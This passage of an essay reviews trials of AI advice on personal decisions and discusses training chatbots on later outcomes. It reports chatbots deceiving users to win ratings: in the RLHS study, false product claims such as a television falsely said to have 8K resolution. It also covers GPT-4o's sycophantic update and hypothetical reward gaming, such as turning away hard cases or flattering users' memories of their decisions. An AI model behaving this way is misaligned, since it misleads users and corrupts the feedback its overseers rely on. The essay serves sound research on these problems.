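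Participants answered questions about their mood and well-being before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later. In the last survey they also said whether they had followed the AI's advice. In the first version, about 95% of participants came back for this survey, with no sign that any group was more likely to drop out. Missing answers are therefore a much smaller problem than in Levitt's coin-toss experiment.

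### How many followed the advice

In the new version, the share of people who said they had followed the advice ranged from 74.6% to 79.3% across the eight advice groups, compared with 55.4% among those who had talked about hobbies. In the first version, the figures were 75.6% and 59.5%.

People followed advice about health most often (70.9%), then relationships (64.5%) and careers (61.4%). All three rates are lower than the overall rate, which is impossible if the calculations cover the same people. The researchers may have counted people who said they had received no advice in one calculation but not the other. The order of the topics makes sense, because someone can start going to bed earlier within three weeks but can rarely change careers in that time.

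People followed advice nearly as often when more was at stake. When a problem was rated very serious, 64% said they had followed the advice, and when the advice had high or very high stakes, over 65% did. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust how much they rely on AI to the possible consequences, and argue that developers need to build in safeguards instead of relying on users' caution.

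This conclusion may be too strong. Other AI models read the conversations and rated the stakes by how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice was. In the first version, their instructions classed job applications as moderate stakes and career moves as high. Few people can complete a career move in three weeks, so many of those who "followed" such advice had probably only taken a first step, such as updating a CV. A first step is usually easy to reverse. Luettgau and colleagues also note that most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems.

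The first version also reports that younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the advice. People's intention to follow the advice, stated right after the conversation, strongly predicted whether they later said they had. The AI's overall sycophancy made no clear difference, although an exploratory analysis linked flattery to a higher chance of following the advice. None of these characteristics was randomly assigned, so they may not be what caused people to follow the advice.

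### How people felt afterwards

Well-being rose right after both kinds of conversation, but it rose less among people who had discussed a personal problem. By the follow-up, it had returned to about its starting level in both groups. The result was similar for all three models.

The first version gives the size of these differences, using a combined score from ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep, anxiety and life satisfaction. The score's units are probably close to standard deviations. People who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group straight after the conversation (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). Two to three weeks later, they scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

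So advice on a personal problem helped the average participant at most slightly more than a chat about hobbies did. It could still have helped some people a lot. For example, if one person in ten had faced a serious decision and gained 0.3 points from good advice, the average would have risen by 0.03, which is within the interval.

Luettgau and colleagues also found that about 6–8% of people in each group had clearly worsened by the follow-up on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety. The rates were very similar whether people had discussed a problem or a hobby, so the advice probably didn't harm a large minority while helping others.

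### Followers and non-followers

Participants who followed the AI's advice felt better at the follow-up, relative to how they had felt at the start, than those who did not. The hobby group had the same gap, so a company could not use the gap alone as evidence that its chatbot works. These figures from the first version show the gap in both groups.

| Followers compared with non-followers | Discussed a personal problem | Discussed a hobby |
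| --- | --- | --- |
| Said the advice made them feel better (five-point scale) | +1.00 | +0.98 |
| Change in well-being straight after the conversation | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Change in well-being two to three weeks later | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The new version has the same pattern, according to 山下. As with the placebo group in the heart trial, the gap in the hobby group suggests that people who followed the advice already differed from those who didn't. They may have been readier to change something in their lives, or more inclined to give positive answers, and so to report both that they followed the advice and that they feel well.

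A few minutes after the conversation, before anyone could have acted on the advice, people who would later follow it already showed a larger rise in well-being than those who wouldn't. So at least part of the later gap can't be a result of following the advice. The gap widened over the next two to three weeks, which could reflect a small benefit from following it, but the intervals at the two dates overlap.

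The first row of the table is even weaker evidence. The researchers asked everyone whether "the advice you followed" had made them feel better, and people who hadn't followed any couldn't sensibly say yes.

### What personal information changed

The first version did randomly vary whether the AI had information about the participant, such as their age and questionnaire answers. Having this information raised the share of participants who said they had followed the AI's advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Well-being at the follow-up was also higher, by 0.05 points (0.01 to 0.08).

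Unless the difference in well-being was partly chance, the personal information must have affected well-being in some way other than by getting more people to follow the advice, perhaps by making the advice better or the conversation more pleasant. If it had worked only by getting more people to follow the advice, as an instrumental-variable estimate assumes, the effect would be 0.05 / 0.041, or about 1.2 points for each person who followed the advice because the AI knew more about them. This is more than ten times the gap between followers and non-followers, and far too large to be plausible after one short conversation. Even with the information, people who discussed a problem ended up no happier than the hobby group.

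### Compared with what?

The AI also gave the hobby group advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange in the first version, and more than half of that group said they had followed it. So the trial compares advice on a personal problem with advice on a hobby, such as which board game to try next. If both kinds of advice helped a little, the difference between the groups would still be close to zero.

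Well-being returned to its starting level in both groups, which suggests that neither conversation had a lasting effect. But every participant had a conversation, so this is only a before-and-after comparison, and well-being could have drifted up or down for other reasons in those weeks. Regression to the mean is less of a worry than usual because the researchers recruited a broad sample of the public instead of people at a low point.

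The researchers also used a second model to filter the AI's replies, replacing any it classified as potentially harmful before participants saw them. In the new version, the filter flagged 0.33% of replies, and without it 73 participants (1.13%) would have seen at least one of these. Ordinary chatbots don't use this filter, so the trial can't show that they are equally safe. The filter was also imperfect, because it was trained on ratings by doctors, counsellors and career coaches, who often disagreed about which replies were harmful. It was designed to catch departures from professional standards, so it could miss advice that met those standards but still turned out badly, such as advice to leave a decent job.

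A different comparison group can make AI look better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of Flourish, an app with an AI coach that recommends short well-being exercises, among American college students. Students who got the app reported better mood and less loneliness than students on a waiting list. Flourish may work better than one talk with a general chatbot because it is designed to improve well-being and students could use it repeatedly. But the comparison group may also explain the better result, since people on a waiting list know they are missing something, while the AI Security Institute's hobby group had a pleasant conversation with the same AI as the group that got advice.

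Zhao and colleagues instead asked what happens when people stop using AI. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, and were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Some explained that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

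This is only indirect evidence about personal advice, because 84% of the participants said they used AI mostly for productivity. The evidence for the drop in loneliness is also not very strong (p = 0.03 and 0.02), and people who knew they were taking a break from AI may have made an effort to see friends. Still, a chatbot could make users slightly lonelier without giving bad advice, because they ask it instead of a colleague. The AI Security Institute's trial could not have detected this, since everyone in it talked to an AI once.

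### Why 75% is compatible with ignoring advice

In laboratory experiments, people typically move only about 39% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice, so Luettgau and colleagues call the high rate at which their participants followed advice surprising. But that rate measures how often people followed advice, not how far they moved their estimates, so both findings could be true of the same people.

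The weight of advice measures how far people move from their initial answer. The researchers in the AI trial did not record what participants planned to do before they talked to the AI, so nobody knows how much the advice differed from those plans. A man who already intends to see a doctor about his back, and is advised to, counts as having followed the advice if he goes, even if it had no effect on his decision.

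Suppose 100 people each discuss a problem with an AI, and 50 of them already intend to do what it then recommends. The other 50 are inclined not to, and the AI persuades half of them. Then 75% follow the advice, but the AI has changed what only 25% do. Levitt's coin-toss experiment found a similar gap between following and influence. Two months later, about 63% of actions matched the coin toss, but the toss had changed only 13% of all actions.

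A conversation also gives people more chances to agree with an adviser than a single number does. The AI learns about the person's situation first, so it can suggest something they are ready to do. In 20 minutes it may make a dozen suggestions, and someone who tried two of them could fairly say they had followed its advice. The AI can also give reasons, which most laboratory advisers cannot. Reasons seem to matter, since Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI that justified it badly.

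There is some evidence that the AI did more than repeat people's own plans. In the first version, participants were more likely to follow advice they had found surprising. But this is only a correlation, and people may remember surprising advice better when they have acted on it.

Researchers could measure the AI's influence by asking people what they intended to do and then randomly varying what the AI recommended, as Levitt did with a coin toss. Until then, the 75% figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of people whose behaviour the advice changed. The true share could be far lower, especially since people reported their own behaviour and over half of the hobby group also said they had followed advice.

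### An AI mentor for Kenyan businesses

Advice can help some people and harm others even when its average effect is zero. Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues found this in a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, which they describe in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Some owners, chosen at random, could ask an AI mentor based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide.

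On average, the AI mentor made no clear difference to revenues and profits. But among businesses that had been doing well before the experiment, those with the mentor did 15–20% better than those without it, depending on the version of the paper. Among businesses that had been doing badly, those with the mentor did 8–10% worse. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because the experiment compared struggling businesses that had the mentor with equally struggling ones that didn't.

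Both kinds of owner used the mentor. The researchers first suggested that those who were struggling asked it about harder problems. Another possibility is that a chatbot offers several plausible ideas at once, and owners with better judgment choose among them more wisely. A shop with thin margins could easily lose money by cutting its prices or paying for advertising, even though both are common advice. If so, a good adviser would have to consider both whether a suggestion is sound in general and how well the person is likely to carry it out.

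This is a tougher test of advice than one conversation about a personal problem, because the researchers measured financial results and the owners ran their businesses for months with the mentor available. The result may not carry over to newer models, which give better answers than GPT-4. It is also unclear whether personal advice follows the same pattern. People with savings and supportive friends might gain more from an AI's suggestion to leave a job than people with neither, but the AI Security Institute's published results do not split participants this way.

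### Five days of relationship advice

Repeated conversations may affect people differently from a single one. In their trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues asked 992 people to discuss relationships with an AI for 15–20 minutes a day, on topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a friendship. For one group, the AI had access to earlier conversations. For another, it had a summary of a long questionnaire participants had filled in beforehand, and for the rest it had no information about them.

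People became more willing to take the AI's advice as the days passed. In the group whose AI knew nothing about them, willingness rose by about 0.3 points in total. At first, both groups with a personalized AI were less willing to take its advice than this group was. That seems to conflict with the AI Security Institute's finding that personal information led more people to follow advice.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that seems to know too much at the first meeting may put people off. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AI with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that its instructions differed from those of the AI with no personal information, and that this may have caused the difference. The two trials also measured different things. One asked people about the advice after each session, and the other asked weeks later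 whether they had acted on it.

The trial also tested whether personalization makes people accept bad suggestions. At the end, participants listed unusual uses for a household object with help from the AI, which suggested some impossible ones. People with a personalized AI accepted no more of the impossible uses than other participants. They also reported no more regret about what they had shared or decided during the study.

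After five days, participants felt more comfortable asking an AI for advice than asking friends, experts or acquaintances. In two of the three groups, comfort with asking people had fallen since the start. In the third group, whose AI used the questionnaire, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The researchers suggest that this AI felt more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person. This explanation is a guess, and the difference between the groups was one of many they tested. Because all three groups used AI, the fall could also have other causes, such as spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

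Nobody in this study reported whether a friendship had been repaired. The results cover how people felt about the adviser, so they can't show whether the growing trust was deserved.

### Handing over decisions

Some people treat an AI as an authority and ask it to decide questions such as whether a relationship is right for them, rather than to help them think. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 68,000 prompts from two public collections. They found that such requests became more common between 2023 and 2026, especially among younger users.

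The researchers then analysed about 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their own chat histories, and found a similar rise. Many of these people had not realized how often they asked the AI to judge or decide for them, and were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. This suggests that surveys asking people how much they rely on AI may underestimate it. But 52 volunteers are a small and probably unusual group, and a tool that labels someone's questions as excessive reliance may itself cause some of the dissatisfaction. People who ask an AI to decide also don't necessarily follow its answer. A woman who asks whether to leave her partner may be testing how she feels about the answer.

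### Signs of regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic looked for people who had acted on AI advice and later regretted it. They used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025, searching for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' own values with the AI's judgments, or lead users to act in ways that did not reflect what they wanted.

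Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had a serious potential to distort the user's beliefs, one in 2,100 their value judgments and one in 6,000 their actions. That last rate equals roughly 250 conversations in the sample. Even rare problems affect many people when a chatbot is widely used. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written for them, then came back to say they regretted it. Some said they should have trusted their own instincts. These are among the few direct records of how AI advice turned out, and the users gave them in their own words, without being asked by a researcher.

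Conversations in which users report back can't show how often advice goes wrong. Users have a reason to return and complain if a message they sent started an argument, but they may never mention one that worked. Others may have regretted sending a message and stopped using Claude. And a user who regrets sending a message might have had the same argument a week later without it.

The researchers also found that users rated potentially harmful conversations more favourably than usual. But ratings were lower than usual where there were signs that users had already acted on the AI's words or adopted its judgments. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs were an exception. They still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they had not discovered that the beliefs were false.

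## Can later outcomes be used to grade and train AI advisers?

Users who seemed to have acted on what Claude said tended to rate those conversations lower than usual, so developers might learn more about advice by asking people later how it turned out. Developers can use outcomes to grade an adviser fairly well once thousands of people have used it, but outcomes are a very poor measure of any single piece of advice, which makes training on them much harder than measuring them.

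### Rating advice on reading it

Researchers usually compare AI and human advice by asking people to read and rate it. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 posts from a Reddit forum for help with self-discipline, pairing each with the most upvoted comment, another well-rated comment, and replies from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters were 161 people in jobs such as teaching, human resources and counselling, who did not know which replies came from AI. They generally ranked both models above the best human comment, and the gap widened when they ranked the replies by long-term benefit.

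But the long-term ranking was only a forecast. The researchers told raters to imagine that people would "follow this advice consistently over the next few months", and did not check what the posters later did.

The ranking also depended on what raters were asked to judge. In a second study, 49 similar raters compared human and AI replies after an AI had edited them. The edited human replies ranked highest for overall quality, and the edited GPT-4o replies ranked highest for long-term benefit. Nobody knows which ranking is closer to what would have happened if people had followed the advice.

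Ratings like these can show whether a reply is clear and respectful, and an experienced rater may spot advice that is dangerous or impractical. But a rater can't observe whether the person would follow the advice, or how they would have fared without it.

Users' own ratings have the same limits, and they also reward agreement. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training reward. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would start to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

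*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* says that OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a delayed signal that is easy to collect but ambiguous. A woman who asked about a quarrel with her sister may come back because the advice worked or because the quarrel got worse. If they have made up, she may have nothing left to ask. No developer appears to have published results from training a chatbot on how users' decisions turned out.

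### An outcome trial, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know which of two chatbots, A or B, gives better advice on personal decisions. It could run a trial like this:

1. Ask each user what they are inclined to do and how satisfied they are with life.
2. Assign the user to A or B at random.
3. Record what the chatbot recommends.
4. Some months later, ask every user what they did and how satisfied they are with life, without mentioning the advice.
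5. Compare the average satisfaction of everyone assigned to A with that of everyone assigned to B.

The first step would show how often the advice differed from what people already planned to do, which the AI Security Institute's trial did not record. The last step includes people who ignored the advice, because leaving them out would bring back the problem of comparing followers with non-followers.

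Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the choice of chatbot changes what 10% of users do, and acting on B's advice raises their well-being by 0.5 standard deviations. The average difference between the groups is then 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

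The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.05, the answer is about 6,270 people per group. If only 60% answer the follow-up, the company has to enrol about 10,450 per group, or nearly 21,000 in total. The number needed is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Users who act differently | Gain for each of them (standard deviations) | Average difference | People to enrol per group |
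| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2,610 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10,450 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 41,800 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.018 | 80,700 |

The last row uses the estimated gain for families who used a voucher to leave public housing. Levitt's estimate for important changes was about one standard deviation, so 0.5 lies between the two estimates. Every row is also based on the assumption that B's advice benefits everyone whose action it changes. If B persuades more people to quit their jobs, and quitting helps half of them and hurts the other half by the same amount, the average difference will be zero however many people take part.

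The company could enrol fewer people by adjusting for how satisfied they were at the start. In Levitt's experiment, happiness at two months had a correlation of 0.47 with happiness at six months. If the correlation were similar here, the adjustment would remove 0.47² = 22% of the variance, and the company would need about 8,140 people per group instead of 10,450.

It could save far more by running both chatbots on each user's opening message before assigning anyone, and enrolling only users who would get different recommendations. If that is 30% of users, the 10% who would act differently make up a third of those enrolled. The average difference then rises to 0.17, so about 940 people per group are enough, even if 40% don't answer. This works less well when a recommendation emerges only after a long conversation. It also misses cases in which both chatbots recommend the same thing but one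 is more persuasive.

For a large company, following users for long enough is probably a bigger obstacle than finding enough of them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users typically run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but each usually lasts between three days and three months. Companies rarely wait long enough to learn how a change affects people over a year, and most of their experiments measure clicks and visits, which the platforms record automatically. A trial of personal advice would need people to answer questions months later.

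Missing answers can seriously distort the result when the expected difference is so small. Suppose A and B are equally good, but 2.5% of the people who would have answered about B are too miserable to reply, and they are all two standard deviations below average. Their absence raises B's average by 0.05 standard deviations, which is the whole difference the trial is designed to detect.

An average can also hide rare cases of severe harm. Anthropic found that about one in 6,000 conversations could seriously distort users' actions. At that rate, 10,450 users with one conversation each would have about two such conversations, so the company would have to look for severe harm separately.

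### Why a single outcome is a poor grade

Good advice often has bad results, and people find it hard to judge advice separately from its results. Asking case by case whether the advice turned out well may therefore not let a company avoid such large trials.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey had told them to judge the thinking behind the decision, which was the same in both versions.

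Across seven such pairs, students rated the decision 0.7 points higher when it turned out well. They gave both versions the same rating in 46% of comparisons, though many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answers. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and also found outcome bias.

If an adviser recommends this operation to 100 such patients, about eight die. Grading each case by its result would give the same advice 92 good marks and eight terrible ones.

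Outcomes are more informative over many similar cases. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, where each draw gives a little information about that share. If 20% of an adviser's patients died from an operation that normally kills 8%, the adviser would probably be recommending it to the wrong people. But the patients might have been sicker to begin with, which is why the trial assigns advisers at random.

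Advice about personal decisions is harder to grade than advice about surgery because many other things affect well-being. If average satisfaction differed by 0.05 standard deviations between A and B, the choice would account for only about 0.06% of the variation in satisfaction, so one user's later happiness would be almost useless for grading the chatbot's advice.

This is a bigger problem for training than for evaluation. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Each comparison provides a usable signal about a particular reply. But a developer who knows only how happy a man is six months after a long conversation can't tell which of the chatbot's 30 replies helped him, if any did. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when the outcomes that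 matter are this sparse and noisy, training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful, such as approval.

Enough conversations would average out the noise but not the bias. Suppose a chatbot mostly suggests starting a business to people with savings, who tend to be fairly happy a year later whatever they do. Training on their happiness would reward the suggestion even if it did nothing for them. To avoid this, the developer would have to vary the advice at random among people in similar situations.

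### Early measurements as stand-ins

Waiting a year for each result would make development very slow. Medical researchers often use a surrogate outcome instead, which is an early measurement that predicts a later outcome, such as tumour size in place of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measurements into one prediction of the later outcome.

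One method estimates a treatment's effect on a later outcome from two sets of data. A randomized trial shows how the treatment affects early measurements, and a separate set of records shows how those measurements relate to the later outcome. In the simplest version, researchers multiply the treatment's effect on each early measurement by how strongly that measurement predicts the later outcome, then add up the results.

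Suppose that after two weeks, users of chatbot B sleep 0.10 standard deviations better than users of A and have 0.20 standard deviations fewer quarrels with their partners. In a long-running survey, each standard deviation of better sleep goes with 0.3 more well-being a year later, and each standard deviation of fewer quarrels with 0.1 more. The predicted effect on well-being after a year is:

(0.10 × 0.3) + (0.20 × 0.1) = 0.05

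The prediction is correct under three conditions. The company must assign the chatbots at random, or as good as at random. Among people with the same early measurements, later well-being must be unrelated to which chatbot they used. And the early measurements must predict well-being equally well for the trial's users and the people in the survey.

The second condition, called surrogacy, is the hardest to meet. Chatbot B might reduce quarrels by advising people to avoid difficult subjects. In the survey, couples who quarrel less may be happier because they get on well, but B's users have only postponed their arguments. The method would predict a gain even though B's true effect could be a loss. Researchers can't detect this mistake from these two datasets alone, because neither records both which chatbot people used and how they felt a year later.

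*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another source of error, which can arise even when the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early measurements. If an easygoing temperament makes people both sleep well now and feel happy next year, the survey data overstate the effect of better sleep on later happiness.

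Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job assistance programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. The programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set those nine-year results aside and tried to predict them from the early results, using records from three other places in California.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Predicted nine-year effect (percentage points) |
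| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, assuming that the early effect persisted would have given an estimate almost double the true figure, because the programme's benefit faded. The surrogate index came close to the true figure. But with only one quarter of data, its estimate was far too low, so a method that works with 18 months of data can fail badly with three months.

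In this test, the early measurements were similar in kind to the later outcome, since work in the second year is part of work over nine years. A chatbot company would probably use measures less closely related to the later outcome, such as relief after a conversation or whether people think they chose well. In the AI Security Institute's trial, relief had faded within three weeks, and in Levitt's trial, satisfaction with the decision was a poor guide to later happiness.

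Online platforms have found that, in some cases, a change's early and late effects were opposite. Sigerson and colleagues describe how YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook weakened the quality controls on what a random group of users saw, and those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

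The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare. At Netflix, results at two weeks led to the same decision as results at two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But the exceptions often involved the quality of content. That is worrying for advice, because flattery, like clickbait, can appeal to people at first and disappoint them later.

A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once a company tries to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the platform sends everyone a notification every seven days, it raises seven-day activity without making anyone more likely to stay. They conclude that a company needs to run at least some long experiments to check a surrogate.

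With those checks, surrogates can still be useful. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to choose which customers a company should target to raise revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company already did. Revenue is much easier to record than well-being, but a chatbot company could run the same comparison.

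### Taking AI away at random

A trial that compares two AI advisers can't show whether people would be better off asking a friend. To test that, researchers can take AI away from a random selection of people who already use it, as Zhao and colleagues did in their study of loneliness. They blocked 36 AI services in the participants' browsers and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

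Loneliness fell by only 0.10 standard deviations, and there was no clear effect on people's emotional state or broader well-being. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.05, they would have needed roughly (0.3 / 0.05)² = 36 times as many people. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI leaves well-being unchanged, though surveying each person repeatedly made it somewhat more sensitive than the plan suggests.

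It also shows how hard it is to keep the groups comparable. Of those who gave up AI for two weeks, 86% completed the final survey of that period, compared with 74% of those who gave it up for one day. This may be because the first group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI and the second only $5.71. The researchers reweighted the answers to allow for the dropouts and got similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for differences they measured.

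Of the people who finished in the two-week group, about 19% broke the rules at least once. Comparing everyone by assigned group is still fair, but it probably understates the effect of fully giving up AI. Participants also agreed to go without AI for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to people who would refuse.

To study personal advice, a company could have its chatbot decline questions about relationships for a month for a random group of consenting users. The chatbot would suggest talking to someone they trust and still help with everything else. The study would then compare the chatbot's advice with whatever people did instead, whether they asked a friend or worried alone. Because some people have nobody else to ask, the company would have to exclude anyone in danger.

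### Training on simulated hindsight

Researchers can have a model simulate outcomes instead of waiting for real ones. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small chatbots to advise shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose one of three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper could not.

Under ordinary training, a larger model played the shopper and rated the conversation as soon as it ended. As training went on, the ratings rose while the purchases got worse. The chatbot had learned to make false claims about the products, such as saying a television had 8K resolution.

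In the researchers' alternative, the simulated shopper rated the conversation only after choosing what to buy and learning whether it met the requirement. A false claim no longer improved the chatbot's rating, because the shopper found out. The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people, who made imaginary purchases.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
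| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, although one led to much worse choices. This is some of the clearest evidence that later ratings can be better than immediate ones. However, the hindsight training only slightly reduced the score on a separate sycophancy test, from 0.685 to 0.667.

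A chatbot can earn a better rating by raising the rater's hopes. Liang and colleagues prove that showing raters simulated outcomes before they rate generally reduces this problem, even when the outcomes come from the chatbot's own model of the world. What the chatbot says can change a simulated outcome only by changing what the user does.

But the simulator still has to be roughly right. In the shop, it only had to check whether a product met a stated requirement. To train an adviser on personal decisions, it would have to predict how happy someone will be six months after leaving a job. A simulator built on Levitt's estimate would predict a gain of about five points on a ten-point scale, while one built on the German panel would predict about a third of a point. Training with the first would teach a chatbot to recommend quitting to almost everyone. The chatbot would be rewarded for repeating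 the simulator's error, so it could give bad advice without deceiving anyone.

The simulation would also rely only on what the user told the chatbot about their life. If a man describes his wife as cold and leaves out his own drinking, the simulated divorce may go better than a real one would. The researchers acknowledge that decisions with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

Work in 2026 has extended the idea mainly to AI agents that carry out long tasks themselves. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) has an agent choose its early actions again after seeing the final result, then uses the difference between the old and new choices to train it. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains agents to run simulated businesses. The simulator can restore a business to a particular morning and run it forward four times with the same random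 events, so that only the agent's decisions differ.

Researchers who can restart several attempts from the same point have the counterfactual that studies of real decisions lack, since nobody can restart a marriage. But they found that when success is rare, a small group of attempts may contain no successes, which leaves nothing to learn from. If 5% of attempts succeed, all four attempts in a group will fail 81% of the time.

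### What training on outcomes could reward

Even with perfect data, training would push a chatbot toward whatever the developer measured. If the developer measured whether people followed the advice and were glad they did, "go to bed earlier" would score higher than "look for another job". Suppose 80% of people follow the first suggestion and gain 0.05 standard deviations of well-being, while 20% follow the second and gain 0.5. The second does more good on average (0.10 standard deviations per person advised, against 0.04), but it would count as a failure for the 80% who didn't follow it. The developer could avoid this mistake by measuring the average effect on everyone who received the advice, if it could measure that effect precisely enough.

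A chatbot could also improve its record by choosing whom to advise. It might engage fully with cheerful people who have savings but refer a depressed man with debts to a helpline, even if he needed practical help. Comparing only people who received advice would reward this selection. Counting everyone who asked, including those the chatbot turned away, removes most of the incentive.

A chatbot can also influence long-term satisfaction. If it talks to someone for months, it can change how they look back on a decision, for instance by often telling them the decision was brave. It could also discourage ambitions that might end in disappointment. In both cases the person might sincerely report being satisfied, so asking later does not remove the incentive to flatter. Records such as sick days or earnings are harder to influence in this way.

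A decision can affect people who have never used the chatbot. If it advises a woman to stop lending money to her brother, her well-being may rise while his falls, and the company would see only the gain. Anderson and colleagues propose adding limits on harm to others to the training objective. To apply such a limit, the company would have to find out how the brother is doing, and he has not agreed to take part.

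Follow-up data would be unusually sensitive because it would link what people said about their marriages to what they did next. Even the survey could be dangerous, since a man might see a message asking whether his partner has left him and learn that she was considering it. Anderson and colleagues recommend that companies collect as little data as possible, and only from people who opt in. But those people may be happier or more trusting than others, so protecting privacy this way could make the results less representative.

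Some people will object to any company deciding what counts as a good life. A man may prefer to keep a promise that makes him unhappy, and an adviser trained to make users happier would push him to break it. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether a chatbot does as they ask, thinks with them or challenges them, and letting them overrule its objections. They admit that default settings and labels would still steer people.

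### Outcomes as a check on ratings

Anderson and colleagues propose using follow-ups to evaluate chatbots first, and to train them only where the measurements have proved valid. A developer could start by testing whether the ratings it already uses predict how people fare.

A developer might build several versions of a chatbot that differ in how readily they challenge users, randomly assign people to them, and measure both immediate ratings and later well-being. If versions that score well on practical usefulness also leave people better off, the developer has some reason to keep using that rating, and it should give warmth ratings less weight if they don't show the same pattern.

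If one version happens to get more cheerful users, its ratings and outcomes will both be higher, and the two will seem linked even if the version affects neither. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to randomly split each version's users in half and take the ratings from one half and the outcomes from the other.

Using outcomes this way is safer than training on them directly, because the chatbot gets no reward for influencing the follow-up answers. It still carries some risk, because a company that releases whichever version has the best outcomes is also optimizing for them, only more slowly. The company's choice would also depend partly on luck. If 20 versions were equally good and 6,270 people answered about each, the top-scoring version would still appear about 0.02 standard deviations better than average.

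The strongest objection to checking first is that it takes too long. A trial with a six-month follow-up may end after the company has replaced the model it tested, and companies will meanwhile keep training on approval, which has known faults. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a person who seems to be losing interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the truth, and ratings of single replies would never penalize the repetition.

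That is a good reason to stop relying on approval alone, but it doesn't justify training on outcomes nobody has validated. Raters could judge whole conversations over several weeks instead of single replies, which would catch the repeated reassurance without waiting to see how the relationship ends. The results of a slow trial also remain useful after the model tested is no longer in use if they show which ratings to trust. But a rating that predicts well-being now may stop doing so once developers train on it, so they would have to repeat the check.

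Advice about sleep would be a sensible place to try training on real outcomes. It has several advantages over advice on whether to end a marriage: results appear within weeks, many people are likely to follow the advice, it rarely harms anyone else, and a developer could compare what people report with measurements from a watch.
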